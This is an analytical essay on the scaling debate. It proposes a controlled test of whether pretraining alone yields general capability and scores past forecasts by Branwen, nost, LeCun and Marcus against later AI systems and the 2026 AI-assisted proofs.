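The base model has 200 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly 150 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 and below the 10^26 that McCandlish gave as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The developer also trains two smaller models the same way, one with a tenth of the compute and one with a hundredth, to show how the results change with scale.

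People must have written all the pretraining text. The developer removes AI-written pages as far as possible, along with chatbot conversations, even those posted by people. Textbooks and forum answers with worked solutions stay. The developer may filter for general quality, but may not tune the filters or the data mixture on tasks like those in the test. The mixture stays the same from the first token to the last, which rules out mid-training, whatever the developer calls it. Annealing the learning rate is allowed because it adds no data.

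An outside auditor inspects samples of the text and repeats the bare-question check that Liu and colleagues used. If the model answers nearly every question without a prompt, the auditor searches again for instruction data. The developer trains another small model on an ordinary 2026 mixture, including synthetic text, to measure how much the data rules reduce performance.

The test has 300 tasks, with 50 each in software repair, mathematics, invented worlds with hidden rules, accounting, legal drafting and planning laboratory experiments. Specialists write the tasks after the developer has collected the training text, and keep them off the internet. Each task should take a professional two to eight hours. Other professionals try the tasks first, and the organisers replace any that most of them fail. Graders judge all the work without knowing who or what produced it, and ignore formatting.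 Microsoft AI points out that one common mathematics benchmark requires answers in a special box, a convention unrelated to mathematics.

Nobody may change the model's weights. Defenders of the claim write the prompts, because they have good reason to make them work. They practise on separate tasks and then submit one prompt for each field. Each prompt may contain 100,000 bits, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method of counting. At two bits per token, that is enough for about 50,000 tokens of instructions and solved examples.

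For each task, the model may generate up to a million tokens, divided among as many attempts as the prompt writers choose. It must then choose one answer to submit, without help from a person or a checker. Like the professionals, it can use a computer without internet access, and it may write and run its own tests. Each task starts on a clean machine with no logs from earlier runs. Anyone who thinks "alone" excludes tools can ask for a second run without the computer, to be judged separately.

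The second part uses the 150 tasks in software, mathematics and invented worlds, where a program can check the result. The developer applies its usual post-training to a copy of the base model, which then gets one attempt at each task. The untouched base model gets 256 attempts of up to 100,000 tokens each, and the checker may pick out a successful one. Graders then read the successful attempts to exclude lucky guesses.

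| Claim | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone | At least 180 of the 300 tasks, including at least 20 in every field | Fewer than 90 of the 300 tasks |
| Latent-ability | The base model solves at least 90% of the tasks that its post-trained version solved | It solves fewer than half of them |

Any other result counts as undecided. The gap between the pass and fail thresholds makes it unlikely that luck decides the result. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% would reach 180 successes less than once in a thousand tests, and one with a true rate of 40% would fall below 90 about as rarely. Each field has a minimum because a model that writes excellent software but can't draft a contract isn't general.

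All the base model's attempts together would take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it, so the organisers could allow more attempts. The expensive parts of the test are the pretraining run, which only a few companies could pay for, and the hundreds of days of professional work.

Defenders should also state in advance how much compute they expect a pass to require. If their figure is 10^27 operations, a failure at 5 × 10^25 doesn't refute them, but the two smaller models will show whether scores are rising fast enough to reach a pass at 10^27.

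## How the missing test affects the scoring of forecasts

Nobody has run a test like this, but people have declared winners in the scaling debate since 2020, usually by pointing to the latest product. Most of those products had post-training, tools or both, and many of the forecasts made narrower claims.

Suppose a defender forecasts that pretraining alone will produce a system that can prove new theorems. A company then releases a system that can, after adding reinforcement learning and a proof checker. The combination was enough. Pretraining alone might have been enough too, but nobody tested the base model. The company's decision to add reinforcement learning doesn't refute the forecast, because it may never have found out how far the base model would have got.

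A finished product's failures are a little more informative than its successes. If the product fails at a task, its base model would probably have failed too, because what was added to it usually improves performance. Sometimes the additions make performance worse, as reinforcement learning did for GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

### What a company's choice is worth as evidence

A critic can reply that if companies adopted reinforcement learning because their base models weren't good enough, that is some evidence against the claim that pretraining alone suffices. Defenders of the claim answer that companies adopted reinforcement learning because it was cheaper.

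The strength of the critic's reply depends on what a company would have done if pretraining had been adequate. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that no affordable amount of pretraining would produce some ability. If that is true, a company will almost certainly add another method, say with 95% probability. If pretraining is adequate but the addition is cheap and useful, the company would probably add it anyway, say with 85% probability. Learning that the company added it then raises your estimate from 50% to only 53%. But if the addition is so expensive that a company with an adequate base model would add it only 20% of the time, the same news raises your estimate to 83%.

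InstructGPT needed so little extra training that OpenAI's choice to use it is almost no evidence about what a larger GPT-3 could have done. The big reinforcement learning runs since 2024 are better evidence, because they cost far more and because OpenAI and Anthropic had both been holding back large new models when the shift began. They count against the view that pretraining was enough at the budgets of the time, but are much weaker evidence against the view that it would eventually be enough with a larger budget.

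### Which forecasts could fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of training compute:

L = a × C^(−k)

Here C is compute, and researchers estimate the constants a and k from smaller runs. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite values of k from 0.07 to 0.35 for various tasks. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by 15% at the bottom of that range and by 55% at the top. Anyone can check whether the next run reaches its predicted loss.

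The strong version of the hypothesis is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so a defender can always wait for the next model. This is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but it is too harsh on the hypothesis itself, because a defender could name an ability and a date.

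### Branwen's forecasts

In his 2020 essay, Branwen wrote about the future mostly by asking questions. In a passage that nost quotes, he asked "what capabilities would another ~30% improvement over GPT-3 gain?" A 30% improvement would lower GPT-3's loss on the same text from 1.73 to about 1.21. OpenAI's later figures are for its own code, so they don't show which model, if any, reached that loss.

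Branwen's 2022 list of forecasts, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, is easier to score. He wrote it for the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, and it covers the following two years. He later added his own verdicts in square brackets, and there is also a note on the page about a third-party evaluation from 4 October 2024.

Branwen made two good forecasts that were not about pretraining alone. He expected that "stuff like Codex/Copilot or InstructGPT-3 will keep getting better". Codex and Copilot wrote code, and today's coding agents show that he was right. He also expected more large gains from fine-tuning and from "inner-monologue techniques", in which a model writes out its reasoning, more than two years before OpenAI's first reasoning model.

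Branwen's suggestion about mathematics is the clearest example of a defender explicitly including additions to pretraining in a forecast. He listed language models that are good at coding, inner monologues, tree search (a program that explores many possible next steps), mathematical knowledge from text, and more computing power. He wrote that together they suggested that "automated theorem proving may be near a phase transition". A system with all of these can confirm the forecast because Branwen included them.

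One of his forecasts does concern pretraining itself. He thought Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be "the high-water mark" for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest dense models with a published size since then, is smaller. But companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so a model such as GPT-4.5 could be dense and larger than PaLM.

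Other items on the list never got a proper test. Branwen expected continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, to be "something that just happens naturally when training online". He later noted that research supports this but nobody uses it in practice. He also hoped for a larger successor to Gato, a DeepMind network that handled many kinds of task at once. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged its AI laboratories and put them to work on Gemini instead, and Branwen marked the forecast "Unknown". That seems right, because Google's change of plan doesn't show that a larger Gato would have failed. The same standard should apply when a company turns from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

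### nost's forecasts

In a July 2021 draft, nost forecast that larger language models would probably automate all the routine language work that a reader could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. But nost also forecast that they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't, that they would remain weaker at abstract reasoning than at other things, and that "little will come of it".

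nost's forecast about reasoning was wrong for finished AI systems, which began to prove famous conjectures in late 2026. It may have been partly right for base models, since the open ones that Zhang, Jin and colleagues analysed did much worse than post-trained models on difficult mathematics. If so, nost described base models fairly well but underestimated what further training could do with them.

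The forecast that larger models wouldn't be smart in any new way is harder to score. GPT-2 sometimes wrote text that sounded like abstract reasoning, so someone could describe almost any success by a larger model as an old ability made reliable. A fair test would need a task that a much larger base model can do but that GPT-2 fails every time in, say, a million attempts.

A scorer should judge the July text as written, but shouldn't treat it as what nost still believed when it appeared that November.

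### LeCun's object on a table

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that if he puts an object on a table and pushes the table, everyone knows the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He argued that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

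LeCun objected to relying on text but still favored prediction as a way to learn. In the same interview, he called learning to fill in missing information "our best shot at the moment", and he wanted machines to learn from video much as language models learn from words. He thought text contained only a tiny share of what we need to know about the world, and he considered it hopeless to write down all the known facts and expect common sense to emerge.

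The main question is whether a network can learn a fact that nobody has written down. Perhaps nobody had ever explained that things on a table move when the table does, but in plenty of stories someone wheels in a tea trolley and then pours from the teapot that was on it. A network that predicts those stories well has to keep track of the teapot, which illustrates Branwen's pretraining thesis.

Chatbots trained only on text now answer questions like LeCun's easily, so his "never" was wrong about the systems as a whole. Their post-training is only a weak defense of his claim, because the instructions and answers they learned from were also text. It would be a stronger defense if their trainers had taught them his example or something close to it.

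Nobody seems to have published a test of the example on a base model, and the training data of models trained since 2022 may include the interview, which explains what happens to the object. A test that avoids this problem would take little work. Researchers could give a text-only base model with older training data pairs of short passages. In one passage, a cup is on a table when someone pushes the table into the kitchen. In the other, the cup is on a windowsill instead. The researchers would then compare how probable the model makes "kitchen" as the cup's new location. If the model has learned that objects move with tables, "kitchen" should be much more likely in the first passage.

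Talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, would be suitable for this test. If it passed, that would refute LeCun's claim, but a failure would prove little because his claim covers models of any size. For the same reason, GPT-3's trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge only weakly supports his claim.

### Marcus's examples and his wall

According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Marcus called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" in January 2020 and wrote that the experiment had failed so far. Locke's hypothesis is that a mind can start out blank and learn everything from experience. GPT-2 was a pure base model, so it was the right kind of system for testing whether pretraining alone suffices, though it was tiny by later standards.

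In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, retried Marcus's examples on a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and Alexander scored it 4.5 out of six on examples that the original GPT-3 had failed. Some of the remaining failures depended on the wording. When he began a story about keys left in a pub, the model wrote that they were now "in my purse", but when he asked directly, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

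Alexander's title credits the improvement to size, but the newer model probably also had instruction tuning, because OpenAI had made instruction-tuned models its default that January. Retesting only the failures also overstates a new model's improvement, because language models' answers are partly random. A model that gets a question right half the time and happens to fail once has an even chance of passing the next time without any improvement.

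The critics' own rerun avoided this problem by using their whole set of 80 examples, apart from a few duplicates. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports "some improvement". The model tested, text-davinci-002, wasn't a base model either, so neither rerun shows the effect of scale alone. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus complains that OpenAI never gave him and his colleague Ernest Davis proper access to GPT-3. That lack of access would have made it harder for them to test the original.

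Marcus made his best-known forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022), writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". As evidence, he cited studies in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that predicting words doesn't measure comprehension, so a falling loss wouldn't have refuted his claim.

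A month later OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator, and Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, jokingly posted a picture made with the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall". But an image generator's results can't settle a complaint about truthfulness.

Marcus's article was mostly wrong as a forecast about deep learning. GPT-4 and the reasoning models are deep learning systems, and they improved greatly at reasoning. He was closer on truthfulness, since models still make things up. It is less clear whether he was right about pretraining alone, because OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat for years, which looked like a wall, and then fell steeply in 2026.

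### Whether tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI

Marcus had also recommended neurosymbolic AI as an alternative, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. One example, cited in Scientific American, is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad problems. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argues that the leading companies adopted his approach, without admitting it, when they let their models run Python code.

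Marcus's main evidence is a chart from the launch of xAI's model Grok 4. It shows that the model scored much higher with tools than without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Marcus called the scores without tools "a strong test of the pure scaling hypothesis" and thought they showed diminishing returns.

But Grok 4 without tools is still a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Removing its tools takes away part of the harness and leaves the post-training in place. In the same essay, Marcus writes that in 2022 people defined scaling as "pretraining data and compute". By that definition, the chart doesn't test pure scaling.

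The chart does support Marcus's view that hybrids would work well. Python is a symbolic system, and the AI researcher François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, considers a language model with a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic. But the chart doesn't establish whether the symbolic part is necessary. The neural network decides when to call Python and writes the program, which is already a fair amount of symbol manipulation. Marcus also writes that companies build this capacity in instead of having the models learn it, but OpenAI trained o3 to decide when and how to use its tools.

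Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a more direct comparison, a robotics experiment in which a system combined a neural network with a symbolic planner to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With three blocks, the system succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which it hadn't practised on, it succeeded 78% of the time, and both neural models failed. The advantage is large, but a planner should do well on a puzzle with exact rules, and the experiment doesn't show whether much more pretraining would close the gap.

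### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, from The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case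 of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, from Radar Digital, describes a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These problems were open, so the models can't have copied the proofs from their training text. The results refute both the claim that systems built on language models can't do original mathematics and nost's forecast that little would come of such systems' abstract reasoning.

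These results don't show what pretraining alone could do. The systems behind the second and third results had elaborate harnesses, and one also had a mathematician's guidance. OpenAI associates its mathematical results with a lower pretraining loss, but no company seems to have published a comparison that gives the base model, without further training, the same problem, proof checker and number of tokens.

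The comparison could go either way. Lean can pick out one valid proof from any number of bad ones, so the base model would need to succeed only once. Suppose a proof has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 98% of the time would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts, which a large company could afford. At 95% per step, it would succeed about once in 140 billion attempts. Outsiders don't know which per-step accuracy is closer to the truth.

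The proofs are now on the internet, and future base models will train on them. The test works for these theorems only on base models with earlier training data, so the companies would have to keep the old weights.

### The verdicts

In the table, "settled" means that the evidence shows whether the forecast was right as its author worded it. "Whole systems only" means that products show whether the forecast was right for whole systems, but nobody has established whether it was right for pretraining alone.

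| Forecast | What seemed to settle it | What that had beyond pretraining | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branwen, 2020: another 30% off GPT-3's loss might bring new capabilities | Later GPT models | Post-training; no comparable loss figures | Untested |
| Branwen, 2022: InstructGPT and Copilot "will keep getting better" | Reasoning models and coding agents | Post-training and tools, which the forecast included | Settled: right |
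| Branwen, 2022: theorem proving "may be near a phase transition" | The 2026 proofs | Additions like those he listed | Settled: right, but after his two years |
| Branwen, 2022: continual learning "just happens naturally" | Nothing so far | Not applicable | Untested |
| nost, 2021: larger models won't be "smart" in new ways | Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning and long written reasoning | Whole systems only: wrong |
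| nost, 2021: "little will come of" their abstract reasoning | The 2026 proofs | Further training, agents and long runs | Whole systems only: wrong |
| LeCun, 2022: a "GPT 5000" will never learn that objects move with tables | Text-only chatbots | Post-training, mostly on text | Whole systems only: wrong |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may be reaching "scaling limits" | GPT-4 and reasoning models | RLHF, then RLVR and tools | Whole systems only: mostly wrong |
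| Marcus, 2025: tool use vindicates neurosymbolic AI | o3 and Grok 4 with Python | Reinforcement learning and tools | Whole systems only: hybrids work, but their necessity is untested |

### Changing the claim afterwards

Both sides have changed what they count as scaling after seeing results. In December 2024, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accepted "in a very narrow sense" that scaling was hitting a wall, because larger models were improving less on difficult benchmarks. But he added that scaling was continuing if you also counted the computing power a model uses after training (quoted in Willison, 2024). That is a reasonable view of AI progress, though it also lets a defender treat disappointing results from pretraining as a minor detail of a larger success.

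Marcus's 2022 article was about the limits of deep learning as a whole. By 2025, he described its target as the scaling of pretraining data and compute, which makes the success of reasoning models much less of a problem for him. He also wrote that GPT-4 "probably wasn't" a pure language model, because he suspected its guardrails included symbolic filters. But a filter that blocks unsafe answers wouldn't help GPT-4 with a law school admission test.

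Some arguments protect a claim from every possible result. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander takes Marcus to be arguing that a GPT model that answered every reasoning problem would still be "something like a giant lookup table". No test score could count against that view, although a proof of an open conjecture is hard to reconcile with it, because there was no existing proof to look up. Defenders of the claim that pretraining alone suffices can protect it in the same way by saying that sampling can't prove a model lacks knowledge, unless they accept a limit on the number of attempts.

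### Rules that bind both sides

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions and methods in advance and use several kinds of metric. That would help with new forecasts, but the following rules also work for old ones.

1. Score the published words as a reader would have understood them at the time. A later reinterpretation is a new forecast with a new date.
2. Before looking at the results, decide whether the forecast is about a base model, a finished model without tools or a whole system. If the words don't make this clear, score the forecast for whole systems and mark it untested for pretraining.
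3. Turn the wording into a probability. "May" and "perhaps" could count as 50%, "probably" as 70%, and "never" or "won't" as a 1% chance that the thing happens.
4. To score a claim that some ingredient is necessary or sufficient, compare the same model with and without it.
5. When retesting a model's mistakes, include the questions that the old model got right, and add new ones that nobody has published.
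6. Ignore excuses such as "the model was too small" or "it only memorised the answer" unless the forecaster said in advance what size or what evidence would settle the matter.

The third rule makes the most difference to the forecasts above. A common way to score a probability p is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Branwen wrote that theorem proving "may" be near a phase transition, and Marcus wrote that deep learning "may" be reaching its limits. Branwen also wrote that "perhaps" scaling would finally disappoint in the same two years. All three count as forecasts of 50%, so each scores 0.25.

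LeCun's "never" scores 0.98 for whole systems, close to the worst possible score. He took a risk, since the same forecast would have scored almost zero if he had been right. A scorer should report how often each person made a definite forecast alongside their average score, because otherwise the safest strategy is to say "may" every time.

Alexander's forecast about image generators is a good model for wording a forecast. He expected a successor to DALL-E 2 within a year or two that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and could solve the problems he had listed. This gives a deadline, a set of tasks and a cause. If the successor solved the problems but also had a new kind of training, he would be right about the tasks, but his claim about the cause would remain untested.
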